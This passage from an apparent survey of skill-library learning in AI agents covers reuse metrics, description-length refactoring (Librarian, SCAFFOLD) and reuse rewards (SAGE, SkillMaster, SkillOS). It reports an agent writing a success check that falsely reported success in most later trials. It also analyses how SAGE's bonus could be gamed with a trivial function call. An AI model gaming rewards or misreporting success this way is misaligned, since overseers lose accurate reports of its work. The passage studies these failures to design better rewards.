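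If each helper function is needed only once, the best library is empty, so a reuse rate is hard to interpret without a count of the opportunities for reuse. TroVE's three reuses in 3,201 questions would be poor if 1,000 questions had needed a function already in the library, but respectable if only five had. Nobody knows the true number. RepoReuse supplies such a count by listing the functions that a reference solution calls. The 2025 follow-up similarly recommends that future tests use synthetic problems built from a known library.

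This defence applies to the systems' ability to build a library, which these datasets may never have tested properly, but it does not restore the original explanation of the higher scores.

### Skills that grow with every revision

Many newer agents store skills as written instructions and revise them after practice. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SkillZip*, measured how long such skills become:

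| Benchmark | Type of task | Length after five rounds, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 | Searching the web | 5.6 times |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Questions from recent mathematical research | 3.1 times |
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing spreadsheets | 6.7 times |

The average was about 5.2 times. Bai and colleagues attribute the growth to agents that keep appending text. After a failure, the agent adds a warning or an example without checking whether the skill already contains it. The same rule can then appear in several branches of a procedure, and the agent may copy a sequence of steps with small changes. In one mathematics skill, two rules each appeared twice, and one of them was an instruction to verify every intermediate product and sum.

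The compression method SkillZip first breaks a skill into its requirements, such as rules, steps and output formats. It then looks for the shortest text that still covers all of them. It moves rules that apply to every branch to the top, and turns a repeated sequence into a shared procedure if that saves text overall. It keeps rules even if they rarely apply. SkillZip shortened the mathematics skill from 936 tokens to 638.

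Across three models and three benchmarks, SkillZip shortened skills by an average of 31.2%, ranging from 27.1% to 36.9% depending on the model. The average score rose only from 0.570 to 0.577 after compression, so a reward based on the score alone would have given almost no incentive to remove the repetition.

Most of the growth remains after compression. A skill that had grown to 5.2 times its original length would still be about 3.6 times that original length after an average cut. The revised skills outscored the original human-written ones, which averaged 0.525, so some of the extra text is useful.

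Compression worked better when it started early. In a separate 16-round test on the mathematics benchmark, skills grew to 2.5 to 3.7 times their initial length without compression. Compressing every revision from the first round held them to 1.6 to 1.9 times, with equal or slightly better accuracy. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the skill reached 2.6 times its initial length when compression started in round 8, compared with 1.9 times when it started in the first round. This supports penalising repetition when an agent writes it, before later revisions build on it.

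### Current agents reuse more, with mixed results

SkillZip measures the length of skills, not how often agents apply them. Newer agents apply their skills much more often than LEGO-Prover and TroVE do. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robots and saved useful code and notes after each task. Over roughly half of 105 simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times across three libraries. One skill, for gripping a wide bowl by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs.

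Final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the skill modules in a library. Some of the unimported modules were old versions that newer ones had replaced. Weaker models reused less, and DeepSeek-v4-flash never called 51% to 71% of its skills again. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) similarly found that the older GPT-4o built up many narrow skills but rarely used them, while the newer GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library and used it more.

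The robot experiments also avoid the flaw in the earlier comparisons, because every task had the same time limit with or without a library. When a model's success rate without a library was between 30% and 80%, adding one raised it by 12.0 percentage points on average. The gain was only 3.0 points when the initial rate was below 30%, and 0.9 points when it was above 80%.

But reuse and success did not always go together. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46.9% of the 105 tasks without a library and 42.4% with its own, partly because it kept applying measurements from earlier tasks that did not suit the new scene. It solved 60.6% with the library that Opus 5 had written. On another set of tasks, DeepSeek-v4-flash gained 18 points from its library, even though only about a third of its programs imported any library code. Its saved notes may have helped in ways that counting imports misses.

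Reuse can also spread mistakes. In one run without an external judge, Opus 5 wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. The check reported success in 699 later trials and was wrong in 91% of them. Every later session inherited it, and the run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two otherwise identical runs. A bonus for reuse would have rewarded each use of the faulty check unless the bonus also required confirmation from outside the agent that the task had succeeded.

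### A reward needs its own measure of reuse

TroVE's accuracy rose with almost no reuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell when it reused its own skills. A trainer who wants an agent to build on its library therefore has to measure reuse separately from accuracy. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to May 2026 in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* and found that most benchmarks for skills record only whether the agent passed. They also warn that a reward for completing tasks does not separate the quality of a skill from the ability of the agent using it.

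Several studies measure reuse more directly. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports the share of tasks in which an agent reads or calls at least one stored skill. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) records where each skill came from. For an agent that edits images, 43.3% of skill calls retrieved a skill from a different task, so these calls were not just the agent rereading its notes on the current task. Ding and colleagues describe D2Skill, a training method that runs each task with and without the retrieved skills and uses the difference in success as a reward.

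| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Number of components in the library | A small library can still go unused |
| Share of tasks that open a stored skill | The agent may read a skill and ignore it |
| Share of skill calls that retrieve another task's skill | Does not show whether the skill helped |
| Components that appear in two or more solutions | Misses adapted copies and depends on how much the tasks have in common |
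| Success with the skills minus success without them | Needs extra attempts, and a duplicate can score as well as the original |

The number of components is the easiest measure to include in a reward. SkillOS, a method for training a model to manage its skills, includes a small reward for compactness. On its own, such a reward would favour deleting useful skills as much as merging duplicates. Measures of use are also flawed, because an agent can raise them by calling skills it does not need.

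A more careful term would use gating and count a reuse only if the component came from an earlier task. It should also account for how much work the component saves. Suppose a call takes 3 tokens. Calling a lemma such as a² ≥ 0 in place of a 4-token proof saves 1 token, while calling a lemma with a 60-token proof saves 57. A reward per call would be the same for both, but a reward for shorter solutions would favour the lemma with the longer proof, provided it also penalised storing the lemma in the library. The 2025 follow-up to the LEGO-Prover audit suggests trying reinforcement learning with rewards of this kind, based on how much a library compresses the solutions that use it.

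## Refactoring into shared libraries by minimising description length

Description length is the number of bits or tokens needed to write down a library together with everything that uses it. Unlike a count of skills or calls, it measures how much a library shortens the work built on it. For a library L and programs P₁ to Pₙ,

description length = size of L + Σ (size of Pᵢ when written with L).

The formula applies the principle of minimum description length, which Bai and colleagues explain as choosing the model that gives the shortest joint description of the model and the data it explains. Here the library is the model and the programs are the data.

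The sum must include both the length of the library and the length of the programs. If only the programs counted, the best library would store each whole program as one function, and every program would shrink to a single call. If only the library counted, the best library would be empty. Counting both favours functions that several programs share. Recreating an existing function adds a second full copy, while calling it adds only a few tokens. A function that no program calls adds its whole length to the total without shortening any program.

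The best-known forerunner is DreamCoder, a 2021 system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues. It alternated between solving small programming tasks and turning patterns common to its solutions into new subroutines, which made later tasks easier to solve.

### When a shared function pays for itself

Nordin and Banzhaf's calculation for subroutines in evolved programs also works for a shared library, except that the second use can come from a different program. A block of b tokens that programs need n times costs n × b tokens inline. As a function, it costs

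b + h + n × k,

where h is the length of the function's header and k the length of one call. The function is the shorter option when

n > (b + h) / (b − k).

With h = 10 and k = 8, a 60-token block is worth turning into a function from the second use, but a 12-token block only from the sixth:

| Uses | 60-token block, inline | 60-token block, function | 12-token block, inline | 12-token block, function |
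|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 78 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 120 | 86 | 24 | 38 |
| 5 | 300 | 110 | 60 | 62 |
| 6 | 360 | 118 | 72 | 70 |

An agent does not have to predict which code it will need again. If a 60-token block is used only once, writing it inline takes 18 fewer tokens than putting it in a function. When a second task needs the block, the agent can move it into a function and call it from both places. This adds 26 tokens to the total, while a second copy would add 60. A score based on the change in description length would therefore favour refactoring as soon as the second use appears, provided the agent may edit its earlier code.

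The same calculation applies to generalisation. Suppose a library has two 60-token date parsers, one for slashes and one for dashes, each with a 10-token header and three 8-token calls. Together they take 188 tokens. One parser that accepts any separator might need 65 tokens, a 12-token header and six 10-token calls, or 137 in total. But if it had so many options that each call took 20 tokens, the total would be 197, and the two separate parsers would be better.

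For skills written as instructions, it also matters how often the agent reads each passage. *SkillZip Pro* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights every passage by how often the agent loads the file containing it. Suppose the same 500 tokens appear in two files, and the agent opens each file in 5% of runs but never opens both. Moving the passage into the main file, which the agent always reads, would save 500 tokens of storage but raise the average reading per run from 50 tokens to 500. It is better to put the passage in a separate file that the agent opens only when needed. On a content-moderation skill, the method removed 38% of the stored tokens and 10.4% of the tokens used per run without losing quality. A version without its safeguards removed 71% and lost up to 26 points of accuracy.

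### Librarian and MiniCode

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied description length to ordinary Python code. Each task in its benchmark, MiniCode, is to write a shared library for a collection of related programs and rewrite the programs to use it. One part of the benchmark consists of human solutions to programming-contest problems, averaging 87 lines each. The other parts are small and large repositories written by AI models.

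Their method, Librarian, works in four steps:

1. A language model describes each program, and Librarian groups programs with similar descriptions, three at a time.
2. The model picks existing library functions that might help with the group.
3. The model writes eight candidate refactorings of the group.
4. Librarian runs the tests and keeps the candidate with the shortest description length. Any new functions join the library.

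In the fourth step, a candidate's score is infinite if any of its programs passes fewer tests than the original, so no saving in length can make up for this. When no candidate qualifies, Librarian keeps the original programs. The first version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* compared only the share of tests passed, so a program could fail a test it had passed before if it passed one it had failed. A revised version requires each program to pass every test it passed before.

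On ten collections of contest solutions, the results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | 90.67%, about 6 points above the original programs |
| Description length | 47% shorter |
| Token count | 34% lower |
| Functions per library | 10.3 |
| Calls per library function | 5.17 |
| Functions used only once | 38.03% |

The higher pass rate is a side effect of writing eight candidates and filtering them with the tests. Functions are reused far more than in LEGO-Prover or TroVE. If 38% of the functions have one call each, the others average about 7.7 calls.

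The single-use functions are surprising because, by the break-even calculation, each should make the code longer. The revised study defends them as a feature. Librarian measures length with a language model's probabilities, and a function that splits a program in a natural way can make the whole text more predictable even if nothing else calls it. Human-written libraries contain such functions too. Some may also have survived because none of the eight candidates did better. A trainer who wants reuse therefore cannot assume that a shorter description length always brings it.

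### Agents that made repositories longer

Kovačič and colleagues also gave the task to coding agents. On the contest solutions, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the description length by 23%, about half as much as Librarian did, and had a pass rate of 84.4%.

On repositories, the agents made the code longer. Each large collection combined two repositories of about 6,400 lines apiece. Claude Code refactored ten such collections with each of two Claude models, and all 20 refactorings increased the description length, by 22% to 115%. In one small collection, it grew to nine times the original. Kovačič and colleagues did not run the full Librarian method on these repositories because the agents had done so poorly.

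Some agents ignored their own plans or barely edited the code. Kovačič and colleagues suspect this happened because the original code already passes every test, so an agent trained only for correctness has nothing to gain from changing it. Nobody tested this by training an agent differently. In other cases, Claude Code wrote and imported a library, then wrote the same logic again instead of calling the library.

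The revised study had more success with production code. Claude Code wrote 15 candidate refactorings for each group of five model files from the `transformers` library, and Librarian chose among them. The description length of ten files fell to 67.2% of the original, and all the integration tests still passed. A library built from five files also reduced the description length of five others to 73% of the original. Each candidate took about 30 minutes to generate and test.

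However, the maintainers keep these files separate on purpose, and description length does not reflect their reasons. For example, sharing one attention function between two models saves tokens even if the teams behind them expect to change it in different ways.

### Why not simply count tokens?

The shortest program is often hard to read. In Perl Golf, players compete to write the shortest Perl program for a task, and the results are famously incomprehensible. A model trained to use as few tokens as possible could learn similar habits, such as cramming several steps into one expression.

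Kovačič and colleagues therefore measure size by how predictable the code is. A language model gives each token a probability p based on the text before it, and the token adds −log₂ p bits to the description length. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/64 adds six. Twelve familiar tokens at one bit each total 12 bits, while six cryptic tokens at six bits each total 36, so the longer but more conventional code has the shorter description length. Librarian uses a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, for this calculation.

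There is modest evidence that minimising description length works better than minimising token count. In a small test reported in the first version of the study, four of its authors compared pairs of refactorings without knowing the scores. Their choices agreed best with description length, but also reasonably well with token count. The revised version reports 129 judgments from 14 people, who tended to prefer the refactorings chosen by description length, then those chosen by token count, then those chosen by the Maintainability Index, a traditional measure of code quality. Only the difference between description length and the Maintainability Index was statistically significant.

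In the revised study, libraries chosen by description length had more reuse, at about 2.2 calls per function, than those chosen by token count. These tests carried little risk of golf-like code, because Librarian only chooses among candidates that a language model has written in its usual style. Reinforcement learning would put much more pressure towards such code, since it changes how the model writes.

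A cap is another way to discourage golf. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, compare each program with a reference solution that experts wrote in a normal, readable style:

simplicity = average of min(reference / program, 1) over four measures

The measures are lines of code, two kinds of complexity, and Halstead volume, which depends on the number and variety of symbols. A program twice as large as the reference on every measure scores 0.5, while a program half as large scores 1, the same as the reference, so shrinking a program below the reference's size earns no extra reward. The drawback is that someone has to write a reference for every task.

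### When probabilities give the wrong answer

A language model's probabilities can also make code look simpler when little has changed. In the detailed MiniCode results, OpenAI's codex-mini refactored eight collections without changing the pass rate or the complexity of the code in any of them. The token count rose by 230 to 234 in each, probably because the agent added little more than import lines. Yet the measured description length fell by 13% on average.

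This is probably because the scoring model reads the library before it scores each refactored program, and any related text makes a program easier to predict. The same effect may account for part of Librarian's 47% reduction. The 34% fall in token count is more reliable evidence that the code became shorter.

The same property could hide duplication. Once the scoring model's input includes a library function, an exact copy in a program is easy to predict. In an invented example, a 60-token copy at 0.1 bits per token would add 6 bits, while an 8-token call at 2 bits per token would add 16, so copying the function would score better than calling it. Counting tokens avoids this problem, since the copy has 60 tokens and the call has 8. Accepting a refactoring only if neither measure gets worse would guard against some of the failures of each.

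### Newer tests of library building

In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Librarian on sets of eight related websites that an AI model had built separately. They compared it with agents that build the sites one after another, move shared code into a library, and update the older sites to use it. The basic version of these agents looks for shared code by comparing embeddings. The full version uses plain-language summaries of what each block does and a record of which functions call which.

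After the sites were complete, an agent applied one new policy to all of them:

| Method | Description length | Lines of code | Erosion | Lines added for the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared library | 34,875 | 9,393 | 0.103 | 936 |
| Librarian | 33,919 | 8,973 | 0.135 | 522 |
| Basic library agent | 34,675 | 8,786 | 0.125 | 380 |
| Full library agent | 34,195 | 8,552 | 0.099 | 256 |

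Librarian shortened the description length by only 2.7%, far less than on the contest solutions. On a second benchmark, in which models write code to reproduce AI research, it achieved no reduction. This may be because contest programs that use the same algorithm have more in common. Sung and colleagues also measure description length differently, scoring each file after the files it imports, both with and without a shared library. That should remove some of the advantage that refactored programs had in MiniCode.

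The last column is rare evidence that duplicated code makes later work harder. The policy change took 73% fewer added lines with the full library agent than without a library. Some of the difference comes from the test's design, because one agent edited all the sites that shared a library, while each separate site had its own agent. The three methods with libraries are easier to compare. Among them, Librarian had the shortest description length but needed the most added lines, so a shorter description did not mean easier maintenance.

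Some faults also showed up in other measures but not in description length. When Sung and colleagues left out the record of function calls, their agent often failed to delete old code after replacing it. The sites grew from 8,552 to 9,068 lines, and repetition and erosion increased, but the description length was slightly lower, at 34,166 instead of 34,195.

Current models are much better at designing a library from a written specification, which is a related but easier task to define. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to build 15 libraries, then gave each library to three other models to write programs with:

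| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| Written by humans for production use | 85.4% | 61.5 |
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 |
| Designed by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 |

Simplicity clearly separates the best library from the worst and from having no library, but the share of tests passed hardly differs, so a completion-only reward would not separate them. A poor library was even worse than none because the models had to write extra code to work around it.

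Orlanski and colleagues also examined why 810 programs were longer than the references. Missing features explained only 14% of the cases. In 64%, the library had something close to what the program needed, but the function was too rigid to adapt or took too much code to use. In the break-even formula, such a function has a large k. Storing the right logic is not enough, since a function that takes 50 tokens to call saves little when the logic takes 60.

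Agents still struggle to decide for themselves what to refactor. *CodeTaste* (2026) is a benchmark that compares agents' refactorings with those that human developers chose. Agreement was as high as 70% when the instructions described the refactoring in detail, but below 8% when the agents had to find the improvement themselves. The lower figure may somewhat understate the agents' ability, because a codebase can have several good refactorings and the developers chose only one. Still, an agent that must notice duplication without help faces this harder version of the task.

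### SCAFFOLD: compacting a web agent's skills

*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to manage the skills of an agent that operates websites. Each skill is a short program with parameters, such as `login(site, credentials)`, and can call other skills. The agent creates a skill only after at least two successful attempts at similar tasks have followed the same pattern.

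The objective is

F = Σ |skill| + Σ |shortest way to write each past success using the library|,

with both lengths in tokens. Every second round, SCAFFOLD tries three kinds of edit:

- **Merging** replaces two skills with the shorter one if they lead to the same result in at least 90% of test situations.
- **Refactoring** creates a new skill when the same sequence of at least three actions appears in at least three existing skills.
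- **Pruning** removes skills that no successful attempt has used in the last two rounds, unless another skill calls them.

SCAFFOLD keeps an edit only if it lowers F and does not lower the success rate on a separate set of tasks. The threshold of three for refactoring fits the break-even formula. If each action takes 8 tokens, a three-action sequence takes 24. With the same header and call lengths as before, a new skill would take 50 tokens for two uses, compared with 48 inline, and 58 for three uses, compared with 72 inline.

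Without compaction, the library grew to about 470 skills in five rounds. Most were near-duplicates, such as `login_v1`, `login_v2` and `login_with_email`. With compaction, it levelled off at about 181, and the share of skills that at least two tasks used rose from about 21% to 64%. Most of that rise came from removing skills that at most one task had used, since the number of reused skills rose only from about 99 (21% of 470) to about 116 (64% of 181).

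He and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. The table shows the share of tasks solved on three benchmarks, of which VisualWebArena requires the agent to interpret images and Online-Mind2Web tests it on kinds of website it did not train on:

| Version | WebArena | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCAFFOLD | 42.7% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| No compaction | 39.6% | 33.8% | 40.0% |
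| Skills from a single attempt allowed | 38.1% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| No skills that call other skills | 36.4% | 30.5% | 36.1% |
| No training on successful attempts | 34.7% | 28.4% | 34.0% |

Compaction raised success by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, the smallest contribution in the table but a consistent one. Having fewer near-duplicates may have made it easier for the agent to find the right skill. The model may also have learned from more consistent examples, because SCAFFOLD rewrites past successes to use the compacted library before training on them. The experiment does not separate these effects. The agent was a small, older model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might cope better with a cluttered library.

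Merging and pruning accounted for 76% of the skills removed. Pruning could delete a skill that is rarely needed but hard to replace, such as one for recovering a locked account. The check on separate tasks protects such a skill only if one of those tasks needs it. SkillZip avoids this risk by keeping rare rules, which makes the text longer. It also keeps identical rules separate when they apply under incompatible conditions.

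In SCAFFOLD, description length affects only which edits the system keeps. The model learns by imitating successful attempts, so it never receives a lower reward for creating a duplicate. Kovačič and colleagues proposed a more direct approach, which is to train a model with reinforcement learning on collections like those in MiniCode and reward it for compressing them.

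## SAGE: a training reward for writing and reusing skills

SAGE (Skill Augmented GRPO for self-Evolution) is a reinforcement-learning method whose reward includes a bonus for reusing skills. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and the University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* in December 2025. They also trained the same agent with a completion-only reward, which isolates the effect of the bonus.

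### Two similar tasks and one library

The agent works in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Spotify, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. It controls the apps by writing Python code, and reads the output before writing more. For most steps, the agent first writes a function and then calls it. To log in to Spotify, for example, it writes `spotify_login(email)`, which looks up the user's password and logs in. A function that runs without an error becomes a skill in the library.

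AppWorld's 750 tasks form 250 scenarios. Each scenario has three tasks with similar instructions but different simulated users. SAGE trains on pairs of tasks from the same scenario:

1. The agent attempts task 1 with an empty library.
2. The functions it wrote go into the library.
3. The agent attempts task 2 with those functions in its prompt.
4. A program checks the final state of the apps and gives each task a completion score between 0 and 1.

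The trainer runs each pair eight times. It compares the eight attempts at task 1 with one another and does the same for task 2.

In one pair, task 1 was to message the user's parents and siblings who had no Venmo account, and task 2 was to message siblings and roommates. The SAGE-trained agent wrote five general functions for task 1, including `phone_get_contacts_by_relationships`, and solved task 2 by calling all five. Before reinforcement learning, the agent wrote `get_family_members_without_venmo` for task 1. That function was too narrow to cover roommates, so the agent had to write another one for task 2, and it failed both tasks.

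### The reward formulas

Let r₁ and r₂ be the completion scores for the two tasks. Let u be 1 if the attempt at task 2 uses a skill from task 1, and 0 otherwise. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The rewards are

R₁ = r₁ + [r₁ = 1] × [r₂ = 1] × u

R₂ = r₂ + [r₂ = 1] × u

Task 2 gets a bonus of 1 if it succeeds and uses a skill from task 1. Task 1 gets the same bonus only if both tasks succeed and task 2 uses one of its skills. When task 1 succeeds, there are four possible outcomes:

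| Task 2 | Uses a skill from task 1 | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Succeeds | No | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | Yes | 1 | r₂, below 1 |
| Fails | No | 1 | r₂, below 1 |

If the agent fails task 1 but succeeds at task 2 using a skill it wrote during task 1, only task 2 gets the bonus. The agent receives credit for using a good skill but not for writing it.

The bonus has a weight of 1 and is capped at 1 per task. It is given only on success, so an agent that calls a skill and then fails gets nothing extra. Because the bonus is as large as the reward for finishing the task, it could in theory lead an agent to accept more failures in order to reuse skills.

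The bonus distinguishes between attempts that all pass. Suppose all eight attempts complete both tasks, but only two of them reuse a skill. The average reward is 1.25 for each task. SAGE subtracts this average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two attempts that reuse a skill get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. The advantages are the same for task 1, so an attempt gets credit for creating a skill that it later reuses.

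### Results on AppWorld

The SAGE experiments started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. Prompting it to build and use a skill library lowered the share of tasks it solved from 39.2% to 30.7%, so it was first trained to imitate 1,129 examples produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then trained with SAGE. The table shows results on AppWorld's standard test set. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent solves all three of its tasks.

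| Version | Tasks solved | Scenarios completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, with library | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| Reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

SAGE completed 60.7% of scenarios, compared with 51.8% for reinforcement learning without a library, and used 59% fewer tokens. On a harder test set, which includes apps the agent never saw in training, SAGE completed 32.4% of scenarios, compared with 26.9% without a library.

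The saving in tokens probably comes from imitating Claude rather than from the bonus. The agent used only 1,340 tokens per task before SAGE began, and reinforcement learning from the same starting point without a library reduced this to 1,284. The improvement in scenarios is less easily explained by imitation, since SAGE beats the version without a library by 9.5 percentage points.

The team also tested the finished SAGE agent with an empty library. It solved 71.4% of tasks, compared with 72.0% with its skills, but completed only 54.8% of scenarios. The test set has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, so the library added about one solved task and about three completed scenarios. Successes were therefore more concentrated in the same scenarios when the agent had its library. That is plausible when three tasks share the same functions, because one correct or faulty function can affect all three. The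 library also cut the average number of steps from 16.0 to 12.1.

### Training without the bonus

The most informative comparison keeps the library, the pairs of tasks and the starting model, and changes only the reward:

| Reward | Tasks solved | Scenarios completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for reuse | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| Completion only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
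| Bonus if both tasks succeed | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |

The reuse bonus raised scenario completion by 5.3 points over the completion-only reward. Reinforcement learning with the same imitation training but no library reached 51.2%, so about 4 points of SAGE's advantage over that run come from training with a library, and the rest come from the bonus.

This is still only about three scenarios out of 56. Each figure is an average over three test runs of the same trained model, so it does not show how much the results would change if the team repeated the training.

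An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* compares how the three agents used their skills. The agent trained with the reuse bonus used skills in more tasks than the other two and called more distinct skills. But when an agent used a skill, it succeeded about equally often under all three rewards.

The bonus also made the library larger, since an agent has to write skills before it can reuse them. The comparison did not count duplicates, so it does not show whether the larger library was more repetitive. Library size is also a poor guide to how much an agent uses its skills. Before any training, the original model wrote more skills than the SAGE-trained agent but used fewer of them.

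Giving a bonus when both tasks succeeded led to even less skill use than rewarding completion alone. The SAGE paper suggests that most successful pairs early in training involved no reuse, so the bonus reinforced solving each task from scratch. Rewarding success over a chain of tasks can therefore discourage reuse unless the reward also depends on reuse.

### Limits of the experiment

All of these results come from one benchmark, and the training pairs were known to be similar. The default test setup also labelled which earlier tasks belonged to the same scenario. Without those labels, finding earlier tasks by similar wording worked almost as well, with 60.1% of scenarios completed, but this was easy in AppWorld because tasks in a scenario share most of their wording. Searching directly for suitable skills, which is closer to what an agent would have to do in a large and varied library, lowered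 the figure to 56.0%.

Training on longer chains, with all three tasks of each scenario in sequence, lowered scenario completion to 54.8% and raised token use to 2,585 per task. The team offers two possible reasons. Task 1 produces most of the useful skills, so the model rarely earns a bonus for writing one in later tasks. The eight attempts also build increasingly different libraries, which makes comparisons between them less fair. Both problems could be worse for a library that grows over hundreds of tasks.

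The bonus also depends on the agent already being able to reuse skills. The original model completed only 25.6% of scenarios when trained with SAGE without any preparation. It reached 53.6% when it first imitated its own successful examples, and 55.3% when it first had ordinary reinforcement learning in the function-writing format. Claude's examples therefore added at least 5 points over these alternatives, about as much as the bonus did.

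The reward never falls when the agent recreates a skill. Suppose task 1 leaves five skills in the library, and in task 2 the agent calls one of them but rewrites the other four. It still gets the full bonus, and the library grows to nine functions. Only an instruction in the prompt discourages this, by asking the agent not to write functions similar to existing ones.

The prompt also forbids skills from calling one another, so two skills that both need a login step must each contain the code for it. SCAFFOLD avoids this repetition by letting one skill call another.

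### Could a trivial skill earn the bonus?

In principle, yes. *Amazon Science SAGE*, a review of the project's published code from June 2026, reports that the training program detects reuse by function name. A call that contributes nothing to the solution could therefore count. For example, the agent might write this function in task 1:

```python
def tidy_text(text):
    text = text.strip()
    return text
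```

If the agent calls `tidy_text` once in task 2 and solves everything else from scratch, both tasks get the full bonus. The prompt requires every function to involve several processing steps, but the reward does not depend on whether the agent follows that rule.

Trivial skills cannot explain most of the reuse that SAGE produced, because they would not have saved the agent four steps per task, but some of the reuse could still be trivial. A trivial function is less likely to fail than a complicated one, so longer training might favour small, safe skills over those that save the most work.

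One safeguard would be to compare results with and without the skill, as D2Skill does, which would make an empty call worthless.

### SkillMaster: credit for a measured improvement

*SKILLMASTER* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, May 2026) uses this kind of comparison in training an agent to edit a library of written advice. After each task, the agent reviews what happened, then proposes a new skill, updates an existing one or leaves the library alone. In one household task, its advice for heating food was to put the food inside the microwave first. The agent noticed that heating worked only while it was holding the food and corrected the skill. In a later test task, the heating stage took two steps instead of eight.

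To score an edit, the trainer chooses four related tasks from the training data and runs each one with the old library and with the new one. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores

1 + (M − steps) / M,

where M is the maximum number of steps. The reward for the edit is then

average change in score + 0.3 × (tasks improved − tasks worsened) / 4.

Here is an invented example with a maximum of 50 steps:

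| Test task | Old library | New library | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | 20 steps | +1.60 |
| B | 20 steps | 14 steps | +0.12 |
| C | 15 steps | 15 steps | 0 |
| D | 10 steps | 20 steps | −0.20 |

The average change is 0.38. Two tasks improved and one got worse, which adds 0.075, for a total of 0.455. During training, an edit stays in the library only if this total is above zero. The agent also gets a small reward for submitting the edit in the correct format.

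Under this rule, a function like `tidy_text` would earn almost no reward, even if the agent called it in every task. A duplicate should also earn little, because the old library already contains the same advice. SAGE has no comparable way to discourage an agent from recreating existing skills.

However, the check is noisy because an agent rarely acts the same way twice, so the scores can change even if the edit makes no difference. If ties were rare, nearly half of useless edits would score above zero by luck. Yang and colleagues report that the library grew from 58 skills to 118, and the agent cannot delete skills. After training, the library accepts every valid edit without a test.

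SkillMaster also keeps the reward for editing separate from the reward for solving tasks. The editing reward affects only the text the agent writes during its review, whereas SAGE's bonus affects how the agent solves the task. SkillMaster's agent therefore cannot make up for a failed task by writing a good skill.

### What the measured credit added

Yang and colleagues tested SkillMaster on household tasks in ALFWorld and online shopping in WebShop, using a model with 7 billion parameters. When they removed the reward for measured improvement, success fell clearly on both benchmarks. Choosing the four test tasks at random also gave worse results than choosing related ones. Further controls show how much the system as a whole contributed:

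| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Group-relative training only | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| With a review after each task, but no edits | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Imitation, then group-relative training with a fixed library | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| SkillMaster | 98.7% | 82.0% |

The fixed-library version is the closest comparison because it shares SkillMaster's starting model and initial skills. SkillMaster beats it by more than 6 points on both benchmarks, but this difference combines the effects of editing the library and rewarding good edits.

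The edits made during training contributed little to the final scores. When Yang and colleagues discarded them and restored the original library before testing, the success rate was 98.4% on ALFWorld and 84.7% on WebShop. The agent could still write new skills during those tests, which may have replaced some of what it lost. On ALFWorld, removing the skills lowered success by only 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had absorbed the advice during training and no longer needed to read it.

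The result was different on WebShop. In a separate test there, the trained agent succeeded in 65.6% of tasks without any skills, 71.9% when it started with an empty library and wrote its own, and 85.2% with the original library. Its own skills helped, but they closed less than a third of the 19.6-point gap between having no skills and having the original library.

Testing every edit lengthened each training step on ALFWorld from about 12 to 16 minutes. Testing would slow training more for a coding agent, since each test task could take hours and every proposed skill would need eight runs. Choosing the test tasks would also be harder. ALFWorld sorts its tasks into six families, but a code repository has no such labels, and a useful function would get no credit if it were tested on unrelated tasks.

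## SkillOS: a small reward for keeping a skill library compact

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to manage another model's skills. Its reward includes a small term that rises as the skill library gets shorter, whereas SAGE gives a bonus for reusing skills.

### One model works, another manages the library

The model that does the tasks, called the executor, never changes during training. The model being trained is the curator, which has 8 billion parameters. Each skill is a text file with a name, a description of when to use it, and instructions. For every task:

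1. A keyword search finds up to five relevant skills and adds them to the executor's prompt.
2. The executor attempts the task.
3. The curator reads a record of the attempt, the executor's own verdict on whether it succeeded, and the skills from the search.
4. The curator inserts new skills, or updates or deletes existing ones.

In one household task, the executor had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. Without skills, it searched irrelevant containers until it ran out of steps. With a skill that advised looking around light sources, it found the CD and took it to the lamp.

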